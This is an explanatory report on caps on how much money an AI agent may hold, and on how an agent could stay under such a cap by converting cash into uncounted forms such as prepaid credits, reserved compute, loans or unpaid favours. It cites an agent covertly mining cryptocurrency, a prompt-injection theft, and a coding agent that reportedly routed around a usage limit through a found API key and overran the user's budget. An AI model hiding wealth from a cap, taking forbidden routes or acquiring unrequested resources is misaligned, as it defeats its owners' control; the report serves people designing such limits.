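# Holding limits on AI agents and the conversion of wealth into forms they do not count

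## How an agent can stay under a holding limit while its means grow

A holding limit is a cap on how much money, computing power or other wealth an AI agent may have at one moment. An AI agent is software, now usually built on a large language model, that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision. By 2026 many such agents could also pay for things. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of agent payments, defines an autonomous financial agent as one that keeps assets or payment credentials over time, plans and executes transactions itself, needs no human approval for each transaction, and deals with outside systems such as exchanges and other agents.

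A holding limit has to define what counts as wealth, and an agent can stay under the limit by exchanging a counted holding, which the definition includes, for an uncounted form, which is useful but which the definition leaves out or undervalues. This exchange is called a conversion. For example, the obvious thing to count is the cash in the agent's wallet, because anyone with access can read the balance. An agent that may hold no more than $10,000 in cash can then spend it on a year of computing time. The agent can still do about as much as before, but its balance has fallen, which leaves room under the cap for new income.

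### Stocks, flows and the reasons for a limit

A stock is an amount at a moment, such as a bank balance, and a flow is an amount per period, such as a day's spending. Flows change stocks, so tonight's balance equals this morning's balance plus the day's receipts minus the day's payments. A holding limit caps the balance, while a spending limit caps only the payments, per transaction, per session or per day.

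A spending limit can't substitute for a holding limit, or vice versa. An agent that may spend $100 a day and earns $150 a day will add at least $50 a day to its balance, or $18,250 in a year, without breaking its spending limit. An agent with a $10,000 holding limit and no spending limit can receive and spend millions as long as its balance never exceeds $10,000.

The simpler reason to cap an agent's holdings is to limit how much it can lose. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, cite an agent named Lobstar Wilde that was supposed to tip someone $100 in cryptocurrency but sent tokens worth $450,000. They also cite an attacker who took $100,000 by planting a command in the input of another agent, AIxbt. Blockchain payments generally cannot be reversed, so an agent can lose everything it holds in a serious enough mistake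 or attack. A cap on single payments would also have stopped the oversized tip, but a small balance still limits the loss if that cap fails or nobody has set one. Papper, in *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets*, writes that an owner can worry less about an agent responsible for $10 than about one responsible for $1,000.

The other reason is that an agent might use money for ends its owner did not set. Marino and Juels argue that money makes almost any final goal easier to reach, so an agent that learned the wrong goals in training has a reason to gather it, whatever those goals are. They regard the ability to acquire cryptocurrency as virtually the same as the ability to acquire resources. Safety evaluators already test for that ability as dangerous, partly because an agent would need to pay for computing power to copy itself. This argument is mostly theoretical. Their closest real case is a single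 incident, and it involved acquiring money rather than using it. An agent under development at Alibaba opened covert network tunnels to mine cryptocurrency without being asked.

A drafter should know whether a holding limit is meant to reduce losses from theft or to restrict what an agent can do for unauthorised ends, because conversion affects these aims differently. For theft, the relevant measure is cash value, meaning what a holding would fetch in money within a stated time. A thief who takes over an agent can send its cash away in seconds but may get little for computing credits tied to the agent's account, so an agent that has turned its cash into credits may have less to lose. For unauthorised ends, the relevant measure is value in use, meaning what the holding saves the agent from having to buy. An agent bent on running copies of itself would have spent the cash on computing power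 anyway, so converting it into credits doesn't hold the agent back. A cash cap can therefore protect well against theft but fail to prevent misuse.

### What agent wallets enforced in late 2026

Nearly all the controls on the market were caps on flows. The American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched Coinbase for Agents in June 2026, and PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026) dates the product's new trading controls to 11 November. The owner can set a maximum value for each order and a maximum total for all orders over a rolling 24 hours. Coinbase checks both limits on its own servers, where the agent cannot change them, but neither applies unless the owner sets it. The limits also exclude several kinds of movement, including transfers between the owner's portfolios and the currency exchanges that Coinbase calls converts.

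Another of the November controls, an automatic stop, does depend on a stock, the total value of the portfolio. In The Paypers' example, once the portfolio has lost more than 5%, the agent places no further trades until the owner switches trading back on. Growth in the portfolio never triggers the stop. Coinbase's separate Agentic Wallets, announced in February in *Introducing Agentic Wallets* (Reppel and Nickerson, 2026), cap the size of each transaction and the total per session.

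Circle, which issues the dollar-backed token USDC, caps how much an agent's wallet can move per transaction, day, week and month. If the owner chooses no caps, a default of 100 USDC a month applies. The caps cover only USDC and its euro counterpart, EURC, although Circle's *Agent Wallets* describes wallets in which an agent can also hold, trade and earn other tokens. This gap would be more serious in a holding limit that covered only the same two tokens.

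Cloudflare, which runs much of the web's delivery and security infrastructure, has announced Virtual Wallets that limit agents to an allowance, a list of approved sellers and a maximum transaction size. In August 2026 users could only reserve a wallet name, and Help Net Security expected the service in the coming months (*Cloudflare gives AI agents wallets with built-in spending controls*). InfoQ (2026) observes that each control checks the current payment against a fixed limit and that none relates one payment to another. This matters for conversion because it consists of a purchase followed by a receipt, and neither is unusual on its own.

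*AESP* (Wang, 2026) sets out the most detailed rules, in a protocol available as open-source software. The software runs eight checks before an agent's payment goes through, including a cap per transaction, budgets over a rolling 24 hours, a rolling seven days and a calendar month, and a minimum balance that must remain afterwards. If the agent creates sub-agents, their spending also counts against its budget. A minimum balance pushes an agent's holdings up, as would proposed minimum capital requirements. The protocol also sets its limits separately for each asset and never converts between assets, so there is no combined cap. A holding limit written the same way would let an agent hold just under the limit in each of ten currencies at once.

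The amount owners pay in still sets a ceiling of sorts. Fireblocks, which holds digital assets for companies, calls the balance of an agent's vault a hard ceiling on what the agent can ever spend, and advises owners to keep it small and refill it on a schedule. Coinbase compares its arrangement to handing over a gift card rather than a bank account. *Agentic wallet contracts* describes wallets on the TON blockchain in which the agent has complete control of the contents, but the owner can withdraw the funds at any time.

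A ceiling of this kind holds only while the owner is the agent's only source of money. This is roughly true of a restricted wallet where, according to Coinbase, agents can pay for certain online services but cannot add funds. Agentic Wallets, however, are promoted by Reppel and Nickerson for earning and trading as well as spending. Once an agent sells its output, its earnings can replenish the balance. Fireblocks's "ever" is then too strong, because the vault's balance limits only what the agent can spend before the next deposit, whoever makes it.

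The closest current product feature to a cap on the balance itself is Auto-Collect, a setting described in Ampersend's *Configuration*. When the agent's wallet reaches a trigger amount chosen by the owner, the software leaves a reserve, also chosen by the owner, and sends the rest to the owner's main account or another chosen address. With a trigger of $500 and a reserve of $150, the software would send away $350 when the wallet reached $500. The setting is optional, and Ampersend presents it as a way to reduce idle balances. It applies only to the wallet, so a drafter who used it as a holding limit would limit only the agent's cash.

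Other launches from the same weeks add no balance cap. Wirex (2026) gives its agent Navoka a bank account, a card and a wallet that can hold three national currencies and several crypto assets. The controls it lists are approved merchants, spending limits, daily caps and permitted countries. An agent using ChatGPT Wallet has no balance to cap for now, because the user approves every purchase and the payment goes through the user's own card (*OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, letting AI agents pay for purchases*, 2026).

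### The arithmetic of conversion

Suppose an owner writes the missing rule and caps the agent's cash at $10,000. The agent starts at the cap, spends $8,500 on things the rule doesn't count as cash, and then receives $8,500 of new income.

| Moment | Cash (counted) | Uncounted forms, at cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| After the purchase | $1,500 | $8,500 | $10,000 |
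| After the new income | $10,000 | $8,500 | $18,500 |

The agent's counted holdings never exceed $10,000, yet it controls up to $18,500. The purchase only changes the form of wealth the agent already had. The growth comes from the income, which the agent would otherwise have had to refuse, hand over or use up. If the income had arrived before the purchase, the balance would have reached $18,500 and broken the limit.

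We say "up to" because the agent paid $8,500 for the uncounted forms, and they may be worth less. If half of the purchase is credit that will expire before the agent can use it, the usable value is $4,250 and the agent's real means are $14,250. If the whole purchase would resell for only $1,700, the total in cash terms is $11,700. The purchase can also be worth more than the agent paid, if the agent buys at a discount or the price later rises.

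The cash cap does not prevent another round of conversion, but a spending limit slows it. If the agent starts with only cash, its total means after t days, with purchases valued at cost, can be at most C + S × t, where C is the cash cap and S is the daily spending limit. They also cannot exceed its starting wealth plus everything it has earned since. With S at $500, the agent needs 17 days to convert $8,500. Under Circle's default of 100 USDC a month, it would need 85 months, or just over seven years. A very tight spending limit therefore limits conversion by purchase, but it restricts the agent's proper work just as much. A minimum balance is less effective, since a floor of $1,500 would allow the whole purchase in the table, and allow it again after each new customer payment.

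There are five main ways to convert:

- Prepaying: the agent pays now for services it will use later, for instance by loading credit with a software provider.
- Reserving capacity: it pays for the right to a set amount of computing power in a future period.
- Buying assets: it exchanges cash for things it can use or resell, such as tokens, equipment or data.
- Lending: it hands money to another agent or to a lending pool against a promise of repayment.
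- Building up favours: it helps others now and expects help in return, with no written debt.

Prepaying, reserving and lending all leave the agent with a claim, which is a right to receive money, goods, computing power or help later. The formula above fits favours less well. An agent that works for another without charge makes no payment that would count towards the spending limit and receives no cash that would raise its balance. The same is true of an agent that accepts its fee in computing credits. In both cases the agent's means grow outside both limits, at a pace that depends on how much work it can do.

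### Evasion and ordinary business

Agents will make most conversions for reasons unrelated to the limit. Polygon, a blockchain network, offers a command-line tool that moves a company's idle USDC into lending pools and brings it back before the next round of payouts. Polygon gives the example of depositing 50,000 USDC, on the reasoning that money earning nothing is a cost. If a limit covered only cash, that deposit would reduce the counted total by $50,000.

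Prepayment is just as routine. Mao and colleagues describe one payment protocol that supports topping up an account and deducting from it, as well as paying by plan, and another that opens a session backed by escrow, money set aside in advance that the seller draws on as the agent uses the service. An agent on such a system prepays because that is how the seller charges. In Wang's protocol, the owner can freeze an agent at any time, but a freeze does not recall escrows the agent has already funded.

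Two agents might each buy $8,500 of data credits from the same seller on the same day. One wants the bulk discount and will use the credits by spring. The other wants to stay under its holding limit when a customer pays it the next day. Their ledgers would record the same purchase. An auditor could check whether the quantity fits the agent's past use, or whether its large purchases often come just before large receipts. These checks help, but an honest agent also stocks up when it knows money is coming. Asking the agent for its reasons helps little, because an evasive agent has every motive to give the innocent answer.

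The limit can even give an agent a respectable reason to convert its money. An agent under the Ampersend settings above, with $480 in its wallet and a long job to finish, would lose $350 of working money if another $20 came in. A sensible contractor in that position would buy supplies first, which also converts the money into a form the limit does not count.

This is a strong reason to base the limit on what the agent holds rather than on its motives. Intent is hard to prove, and if the worry is that the agent could use large means for ends its owner never set, those means are equally large whatever the motive for acquiring them. But such a rule also restricts purchases the agent needs for its work. Drafters will then want to exempt some classes of holdings, and each exemption gives the agent another place to put wealth. Motive still matters when the owner decides how to respond. An agent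 that bought too many credits needs a better purchasing rule, whereas one that worked out how to get around its cap has given its owner a reason to doubt it on other matters too.

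## Evidence that holders move wealth into uncounted forms

Nobody appears to have measured how AI agents respond to a holding limit. But governments have capped or taxed the wealth of people and companies for decades, and economists have studied how the holders responded. Their findings can help someone drafting a limit judge how much wealth an agent might move into forms the limit does not count, and how.

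### A holding limit on people

Supplemental Security Income (SSI) is a US programme that pays a monthly benefit to people who are aged, blind or disabled and have little income. To qualify, an individual can have at most $2,000 in countable resources, and a couple at most $3,000. These limits have been in place since 1989 and do not rise with inflation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Security Income (SSI)* (2014). The Social Security Administration's *Understanding Supplemental Security Income SSI Resources* (2025) lists the same figures.

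The federal regulation that the Congressional Research Service cites defines a resource as cash, another liquid asset, or any other property that the owner could turn into money to live on. This definition considers property's cash value and ignores its usefulness to the owner. If a holding limit for AI agents used the same definition, it would not count computing credits that an agent could neither sell nor return for a refund, however much work the agent could do with them.

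The programme also excludes many things that meet the definition. The Social Security Administration's *SI 01110.210 Excluded Resources* (2024) lists more than 30 exclusions. Over half have no limit on value or duration, including the recipient's home, one vehicle used for transport, and household goods. Most of the others have a limit, including certain prepaid burial contracts and the savings accounts that states offer to disabled people under the Achieving a Better Life Experience (ABLE) programme. An ABLE account can hold $100,000 uncounted, fifty times the individual limit.

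Suppose a recipient who owns no car has $10,000 in the bank mid-month. Moving $8,500 out would leave $1,500 there, which is under the limit, but the result depends on where the money goes.

| Use of the $8,500 | Treatment at the next count |
|---|---|
| Buys the household's only car, for transport | Does not count, whatever the car is worth |
| Pays it into an ABLE account, if eligible | Does not count, up to $100,000 in the account |
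| Buys a prepaid burial contract | Does not count if the contract qualifies, within a limit |
| Buys shares | Counts |
| Gives it to a brother | May cost the recipient up to 36 months of benefits |

SSI's penalty for giving money away also covers selling something for less than it is worth, and its length depends on the value transferred. Exchanges at a fair price carry no penalty. SSI therefore lets people change the form of their wealth but discourages them from giving it to someone who might later give it back. This suits a programme whose recipients need a home and a car, but it would suit a limit on an AI agent only if the owner were content for the agent to hold any amount of wealth in exempt forms.

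The Social Security Administration counts an SSI recipient's resources at the beginning of each month and pays no benefit for that month if they exceed the limit. A recipient could hold $10,000 for three weeks between counts and still pass the resource test. But SSI also tests income. If a recipient with no other income earns $1,085 in a month, the agency disregards $85 and half of the rest, then reduces the benefit by the remaining $500. An agent that converts its cash and refills its balance from new income faces no such deduction unless the holding limit includes one.

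Congress has had to change which assets SSI counts on at least one occasion. Before 1999, SSI did not count assets that a person had placed in an irrevocable trust, which its creator cannot cancel. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Foster Care Independence Act then made those assets count, except where the trust could never pay out for the person or their spouse. SSI also attributes part of a spouse's or parent's resources to the applicant, which limits how much applicants can shelter by keeping money with relatives. It reduces the $1,500 exclusion for burial funds by the face value of the recipient's life insurance and by any money in an irrevocable burial trust, so that nobody can claim several exclusions for the same funeral.

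The Plan for Achieving Self-Support is the exemption most like one an agent would need. A recipient lists a specific employment goal, a timeline, and the goods and services the goal requires, with their costs. Specialist staff must approve the plan. Money and equipment in an approved plan do not count, whatever their value, but a recipient who fails to carry out the plan may lose eligibility and have to repay benefits. Approval and the threat of repayment take the place of a cap on value, and every plan takes staff time.

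### Cars and welfare

Cash welfare for American families with children had a similar asset test. Before 1996 a household typically lost eligibility if it had more than $1,000 in assets, not counting the first $1,500 of each vehicle's value. The welfare reform of that year let states set their own rules, and some exempted vehicles altogether.

Sullivan (2005), in *Welfare Reform, Saving, and Vehicle Ownership*, used differences in asset rules between states and over time to estimate how single mothers with little education responded, relative to a comparison group. Replacing a $1,500 vehicle exemption with a full one raised their probability of owning a car by 20 percentage points. Sullivan found little evidence that asset limits affected the mothers' liquid wealth, and the mothers did not appear to swap liquid savings for cars when the vehicle rules loosened. The journal version, Sullivan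 (2006), reported the same pattern.

This result gives no evidence of conversion in the strict sense, because the exempt form of wealth grew a great deal without reducing the counted form. One plausible reason is that many of these families had too little cash for the limit to constrain them. Nor is there evidence that ineligible households cut their vehicle holdings to qualify. The 20 points still matter to anyone drafting a limit, because the families' total means grew in the form that the states had stopped counting. An AI agent's total means also grow if it takes its fees in computing credits that a limit does not count.

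Nam (2007), in *Welfare reform and asset accumulation*, found that the earlier a state had raised its asset limit, the more likely welfare recipients were to build up financial assets and have a bank account. This suggests that the old limits had reduced the savings they counted, although other research found that the limits themselves had no effect. The evidence on how people respond to a cap is therefore mixed, and weaker than the evidence that they respond to an exemption.

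### Spain's exemption for company owners

Spain is a clearer case of wealth moving into an exempt class. In 1994 it exempted shares in some closely held companies, those with few owners and no publicly traded shares, from its annual wealth tax. To qualify, an owner had to hold at least 20% of the shares, play a substantial role in running the company, and earn more than half of their labour and business income from it. The government lowered the ownership threshold to 15% in 1995, and from 1997 a family could qualify by holding 20% between them.

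Owners still had to declare their exempt shares, so the tax records include both exempt and taxable shares. Among the richest 0.01% of wealth holders, exempt shares rose from about 15% of all closely held shares in 1994 to 77% in 2002.

This could have happened because lower taxes encouraged the exempt businesses to grow, or because owners of taxable businesses rearranged their affairs to qualify for the exemption, for instance by buying a few more shares or giving up an outside job. The value of taxable shares fell, which growth in the exempt businesses alone would not have caused.

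| Closely held shares, in millions of 2005 euros | 1993 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1%: exempt | 17,073 | 66,274 |
| Top 1%: taxable | 34,161 | 26,942 |
| Top 0.01%: exempt | 5,039 | 15,280 |
| Top 0.01%: taxable | 8,478 | 4,615 |

The 1993 split is an estimate, since the exemption did not yet exist. It is based on the share of wealth that qualified in 1994, before most owners had time to reorganise, adjusted upward for the looser rules of 1995 and 1997. On that basis, and allowing for any growth the lower tax caused, the qualifying share rose from a third to about two-thirds for the top 1%, and from 37% to over 80% for the top 0.01%.

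The calculation assumes that, without the reform, closely held shares would have grown as fast as other financial wealth. This is a strong assumption, but it doesn't have to hold exactly. For the top 1%, the estimated shifting would disappear only if those shares would otherwise have lost about 15% of their real value between 1993 and 2002, and they had been growing before the reform. Estimates of how much the exempt businesses grew in response to the tax cut are much less stable, and some are negative.

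The shifting made the exemption more expensive. The reform would have cost about €99 million in tax from the top 0.01% if nobody had changed their behaviour, but the estimate that includes behaviour is €286 million. For the top 1%, the loss was between 10% larger and about twice as large as it would have been without behavioural changes, depending on the years compared. A drafter who estimates the size of an exemption from what agents hold in that class today risks underestimating it, because agents may move more wealth into the class once it is exempt.

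Spanish owners could often change a company's category by changing a fact about themselves, without exchanging the company for another kind of asset. An agent might do this too if its limit exempts "working capital for current projects" and the agent decides what counts as a project.

### Banks on the last day of the year

Regulators require global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure could damage the world's financial system, to hold extra capital. The amount depends on a score that regulators have based largely on the bank's year-end position. This encourages window dressing, which SUERF's *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* defines as temporarily reducing market activity and balance sheet items before a reporting date to lower the resulting requirements.

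Pliszka and Schlam, in *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, examined large international banks over eight years. Global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) cut their exposures at the end of the year twice as strongly as other banks did, and also increased them more strongly than other banks at the start of the next. The comparison matters because all banks have reasons to slow down in late December. In *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest*, Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2022) also found year-end reductions, which were larger at banks that had more to gain and at banks that could adjust their balance sheets more easily.

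The G-SIB rules appear to account for around half of the year-end fall in the face value of privately negotiated derivatives, or about €30 trillion. In the European Union, up to 13 banks would have faced closer supervision and higher capital requirements between 2014 and 2020 if they had not lowered their year-end figures.

American banks dispute that they do this. The Financial Services Forum's *GSIB Scores and Window Dressing* reviews US data from 2018 to 2023 and finds no "clear, compelling, and incontrovertible case" for systematic window dressing. The Forum's members are the banks in question, and "incontrovertible" is a demanding standard. Still, the paper's argument that wider economic forces may affect both G-SIBs and other banks is a good reason not to treat every December dip as evasion.

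A bank that shrinks for a few days exploits the timing of the count rather than a gap in the list of counted assets. An agent could do the same with refundable credit by buying it an hour before the count and cancelling it an hour after. SSI's monthly count has the same weakness, so counting dates matter even when wealth is well defined.

### What AI agents have done so far

As of October 2026, no one appears to have documented a case of an AI agent converting its holdings to stay under a cap. This is weak evidence that agents wouldn't do so, since few have had such a cap. An agent that converted successfully would also report a balance under the cap, so its owner might have no reason to look further.

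The nearest systematic record concerns overspending. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collected 63 confirmed incidents of agents running up unplanned costs between 2023 and 2026, drawn from 21 open-source projects for building or running agents. The worst reported loss was about $2,150. Khan sorts the cases by technical cause rather than by whether the agent set out to exceed its budget, but most of the causes are typical of accidents. Across a wider set of 110 entries, which includes feature requests and design gaps that developers had acknowledged, 27 involved retry loops, 22 involved poor visibility of costs, and 12 involved software with no budget feature. Eleven involved problems that arose when an agent delegated work to others. To address these, Khan built a software budget that cannot be duplicated.

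None of Khan's eight categories is for an agent that deliberately worked around a cap. The counts are rough, since two people who sorted the entries independently agreed only moderately on the categories. Khan searched public issue trackers for words such as "runaway" and "infinite loop", and makes no claim about how common overruns are. More importantly for a drafter, conversion need not cause an overrun. An agent that spends $8,500 of its own money on credits has stayed within its budget, so nobody would file a complaint for Khan to find.

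Khan's own software gives an example of innocent conversion. Before each call to a language model, it reserves a cautious estimate of the cost, by default four to six times what the call actually costs. A business running 1,000 sessions a day at an average cost of 50 cents would spend $500 but reserve $3,000. On a prepaid account, an agent with this safeguard would tie up far more money than it spent, only to avoid going over budget.

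Deliberate conversion would take some planning, and agents have been poor at planning their costs. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five leading models doing four kinds of task: moving boxes in a puzzle, searching for information, fixing software, and managing a warehouse with limits on money, time and space. They then replayed each run up to a given step and asked the same model either to estimate a range for the cost of finishing or to declare the task impossible.

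In all twenty combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. The ranges they estimated contained the true figure at most about half the time, and usually much less often. On runs that eventually failed, the models rated success as more than 70% likely after using 60% of the budget. Success at the tasks correlated only weakly with the quality of the estimates, at about 0.35.

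Lin and colleagues tested forecasts and gave no agent a reason to hide wealth. An agent that underestimates its costs seems more likely to run out of credits than to stockpile them, so an unusual stockpile might deserve more attention than an unusual shortage. But weak forecasting does not protect a holding limit, because an agent can stay under a $10,000 cap just by noticing that a payment is coming and buying something first. Training also improves forecasting. It raised a smaller model's accuracy in judging whether a task was still feasible from 25.5% to about 90%, although the model's cost ranges still contained the true figure only 47% of the time.

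The report that most resembles conversion comes from one user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and no one has independently verified it. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit, then wrote its own metered-API runner* (2026), a user posting as dev112 describes splitting a large image and video job across ten sessions on a ChatGPT subscription. When one session reached the subscription's usage limit, it reportedly wrote scripts that called OpenAI's pay-per-use service instead, using an access key from a settings file in its working folder. The scripts made 1,917 requests in a day and cost about $453. The user's July bill was $812.47, although they had set a spending limit of $600.

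The limit in this story was a usage quota, and the money belonged to the user, so the agent converted no holdings of its own. The agent also broke no explicit instruction, because the user had forbidden the ChatGPT website but had not mentioned the paid service. The case resembles conversion because the limit covered one route to computing power and the agent took another. Nothing in the user's description suggests that the agent wanted to evade control. It had been told to keep working until the batch was complete, and it found a way to do so. The user discovered the charges on the billing page, because the agent's request log did not record calls made by the scripts.

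### From people and banks to agents

The human evidence applies least directly to AI agents when it comes to the incentive to convert wealth. A welfare recipient over the limit loses an income, a Spanish company owner pays tax, and a bank has to hold more capital. An agent loses nothing by reaching its cap unless the cap interferes with something it is trying to do, as when an automatic sweep takes money it needs for a job. The strength of the incentive therefore depends partly on where the drafter sets the cap. A cap well above what the agent's work requires gives an honest agent little reason to convert wealth, but it also lets an agent with aims of its own hold more.

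The evidence on ease of conversion applies better to AI agents. Behn and colleagues found larger effects where banks could adjust their balance sheets more easily, and an agent can buy credits through the software it already uses. Company owners in Spain had to acquire shares or give up jobs, and the exempt portion of their wealth was still rising eight years after the reform, but an agent could make a comparable adjustment in minutes. If thousands of agents run on the same model and one finds a useful gap, the others are likely to find it too, whereas human taxpayers differ in their advisers, circumstances and willingness to bother.

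Exemptions that do little harm for people can be dangerous for agents. SSI doesn't count a recipient's home or household goods, whatever their value, but a person can live in only one home and gains little from a second sofa. An agent with twice as much computing power can run twice as many copies or tasks, so exempting computing power without a limit on its value would let an agent add far more to what it can do.

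Penalties may also deter agents less than they deter people. Losing benefits for up to 36 months is a serious penalty for someone who depends on them, but an agent may not care about being suspended, or its owner may start another. To be effective, the penalty should fall on whoever benefits from the agent's earnings.

The 20-point rise in car ownership, the move to over 80% exempt in Spain and the doubled year-end cuts at banks should not be used directly to forecast how much agents will respond. A drafter can get more relevant figures by running the same agent in a simulated market with and without a cash cap, keeping its income and work the same. If the agent buys more credits just before payments arrive when it is capped, the difference estimates the limit's effect. The estimate will be too low if the agent recognises the simulation and behaves better than it would with real money.

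## Choosing a definition of wealth

A holding limit needs a definition of wealth that specifies which holdings count and how to value each one. An agent's counted wealth is the sum of those values. If the agent pays p for something counted at v, its counted wealth falls by p − v, and it can take in that much more income without exceeding its cap. A definition resists conversion to the extent that it keeps this difference small.

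Consider an agent that has spent $8,500 on four things and earned the money back.

| Holding | Price paid | Cash value | Value in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| API credits | $3,000 | $0 | $3,000 |
| Reserved GPU time | $2,000 | $1,600 | $2,000 |
| Equipment | $1,500 | $900 | $1,500 |
| Loan to another agent | $2,000 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| Total | $18,500 | $14,300 | $18,300 |

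The credits pay for calls to another company's software through its programming interface (API), and the agent cannot resell them or get a refund. The reserved time is on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models, and would resell for 80% of its price. The equipment would resell for 60% of its price. The loan is due within 30 days, with an expected recovery of 90%.

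Five definitions, from narrow to broad, give this agent different totals and leave it different amounts of room.

| Definition | Counted total | Room created by the $8,500 of purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | $10,000 | $8,500 |
| Cash plus liquid assets | $10,000 to $14,300 | $4,200 to $8,500 |
| Whatever the agent could turn into cash | $14,300 | $4,200 |
| Everything the agent has, at cost | $18,500 | $0 |
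| Everything the agent has, at value in use | $18,300 | $200 |

### Cash and liquid assets

The narrowest definition of wealth is the sum of the balances in the agent's wallets and bank accounts. Software can read these balances at any moment at almost no cost, and people will rarely disagree about the total, but this definition doesn't count anything bought in the four purchases.

Even "cash" needs careful wording. *IAS 7 Statement of Cash Flows* (IFRS Foundation, 2026), an accounting standard that companies in many countries follow, defines cash as cash on hand and demand deposits. A USDC balance is not clearly either, so a limit that copied this definition might leave out most of an agent's money. Naming the tokens and accounts that count is safer.

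Money whose use is restricted by contract should usually count as well. An agent that has promised to spend a deposit only on one customer's job can still send the money elsewhere. *Improving consistent application of the definition of cash equivalents* (2026), by staff of the International Accounting Standards Board, summarises a 2022 ruling that a demand deposit remains cash even if a contract with a third party restricts its use, unless the restriction changes the nature of the deposit.

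Adding liquid assets, which the agent can quickly turn into money, closes the simplest gap, where the agent moves cash into a savings product and takes it back a week later. But the total then depends on the definition of "liquid". IAS 7 adds only cash equivalents, which are short-term, highly liquid investments that convert readily into known amounts of cash and carry an insignificant risk of changes in value. The loan in the example does not qualify because the agent expects to lose a tenth of it, so the total stays at $10,000.

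A US benefits rule in J. J. Keller's *What types of resources do we count?* (2024) counts cash, financial accounts and other financial instruments that convert into cash within 20 workdays. It lists promissory notes as ordinarily liquid. Counting the loan at its expected recovery would bring the total to $11,800. But 20 workdays is four weeks, so a loan due on the thirtieth day would count only if the agent could sell it sooner. The Social Security Administration's *Determining the Liquidity/Nonliquidity of Resources* (1992), a set of instructions for SSI, uses the same 20-workday test but does not limit it to financial instruments. GPU time and equipment that would sell within four weeks then count too, bringing the total to $14,300.

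Rules about maturity can also create a loophole. An investment normally qualifies as a cash equivalent only if it matures within three months of the day the holder acquired it. According to the IASB staff, a 2013 ruling confirmed that the time left at the reporting date doesn't matter. If a holding limit used this test, an agent could buy a four-month government bill and keep it out of the count until it paid out. The drafter should measure the time to maturity from the date of the count.

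An earlier ruling, in 2009, held that being redeemable at any time at the market price is not enough to make units in a money market fund cash equivalents. By the same reasoning, a deposit in the lending pools that Polygon's tool uses might not be a cash equivalent, even if the agent could withdraw it within minutes.

Under IAS 7, whether an investment counts as a cash equivalent also depends on its purpose: it must be held to meet short-term cash commitments. The IASB staff want to move this purpose test into the definition itself. Auditors can check a company's stated purpose against how it manages its cash. But an AI agent would supply most of the evidence of its own purpose, so a holding limit should leave the test out.

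### What the agent could sell

A broader definition counts anything the agent could turn into cash, valued at the price it could get within a stated time, minus the cost of selling. The Social Security Administration's *Subpart L—Resources and Exclusions* uses this type of definition for resources under SSI.

The IFRS Foundation's *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* defines a related accounting measure, fair value, as the price a seller would receive in an orderly transaction between market participants. Fair value does not deduct selling costs or assume that the seller is in a hurry, so it will often exceed what an agent could raise by tomorrow. The time a limit allows for the sale can greatly affect the total. If it allows one day and nobody will buy the loan that fast, the example total drops from $14,300 to $12,500.

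An asset's cash value is easy to measure when it has an active market. Used equipment and part-used GPU reservations have fewer buyers, so someone has to estimate their resale price. The estimate also depends on quantity, because a buyer who would take ten hours of GPU time at 80% of its original price might not take ten thousand.

The API credits show the main weakness of this definition. They cost $3,000 and will do $3,000 worth of work, but they count as $0 because nobody can sell them. The SSI regulation, which FindLaw (2025) reproduces, expressly excludes property that the owner cannot liquidate. If the agent now spends its $10,000 of cash on more of these credits, its cash value falls from $14,300 to $4,300, while the cost of everything it has remains $18,500. Under a cap of $15,000, it could then take in another $10,700 and convert that as well, and the definition alone would let it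 repeat this indefinitely.

The seller's refund policy would also decide how much an agent could hold. Fully refundable credits would count at full price and non-refundable credits at zero, although both buy the same computing.

This gap matters more for an AI agent than for a person, because computing power may be what the agent wants money for. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) makes much the same argument about power in general that Marino and Juels make about money, but only for sufficiently strategic and intelligent agents. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) are more cautious in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, where they argue that the usefulness of extra resources depends on the system and the constraints on it.

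The step from resources in general to computing power is inferred from how agents run. Every action an agent takes uses computing time, and an agent doesn't need to spend money on rent or groceries.

Unsaleable credits are less flexible than cash. The agent cannot pay a person with them, and the issuing company can close the account. That might justify valuing them somewhat below their price, but not at zero, unless the owner cares only about theft.

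### What counts as an asset

A definition that includes the credits has to start from what the agent has rather than what it could sell. Accountants already have a general definition of this sort. The IFRS Foundation defines an asset as a "present economic resource controlled by the entity as a result of past events", where an economic resource is any right that could bring its holder economic benefits.

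Several parts of this definition suit a holding limit well:

- Rights to receive goods or services qualify, and the benefit can be a payment that the holder avoids. Prepaid credits are therefore assets whether or not anyone would buy them.
- The benefit does not have to be likely. A loan with a one-in-ten chance of repayment is still an asset, though a much less valuable one.
- The right must already exist as a result of something that has happened. Income that the agent merely hopes to earn next month does not count.
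- Rights that everyone has at no significant cost are typically not assets, so an agent's access to free public software would not use up its limit.

The definition also helps show when a reservation becomes wealth. If an agent agrees to buy GPU time next month and neither side has done anything yet, it has a combined right and duty to make an exchange, which is an asset only if the terms are favourable. Once the agent has paid, its right to receive the computing time is an asset.

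The difficulty is the word "controlled". Under the Conceptual Framework, an entity controls a resource if it can direct the resource's use and obtain the benefits. A resource that a custodian only holds for another party is not the custodian's asset. AI agents normally hold money for their owners, so on a literal reading the agent in the example has no assets and would satisfy any limit.

The drafter can solve this by keeping the first half of the control test and dropping the second. A holding then counts if the agent can direct its use, regardless of who legally owns it or would profit from it. This wording also handles shared accounts sensibly. If the agent may spend up to $500 from its owner's bank account, only $500 counts. If a person must approve every purchase, as with ChatGPT Wallet, nothing in the account counts.

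Control also does not have to rest on a legal right. The Conceptual Framework gives the example of a company that controls unpatented know-how because it can keep the know-how secret. An agent that knows the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet is in a similar position, since it can spend the contents even if its owner has forgotten the wallet exists.

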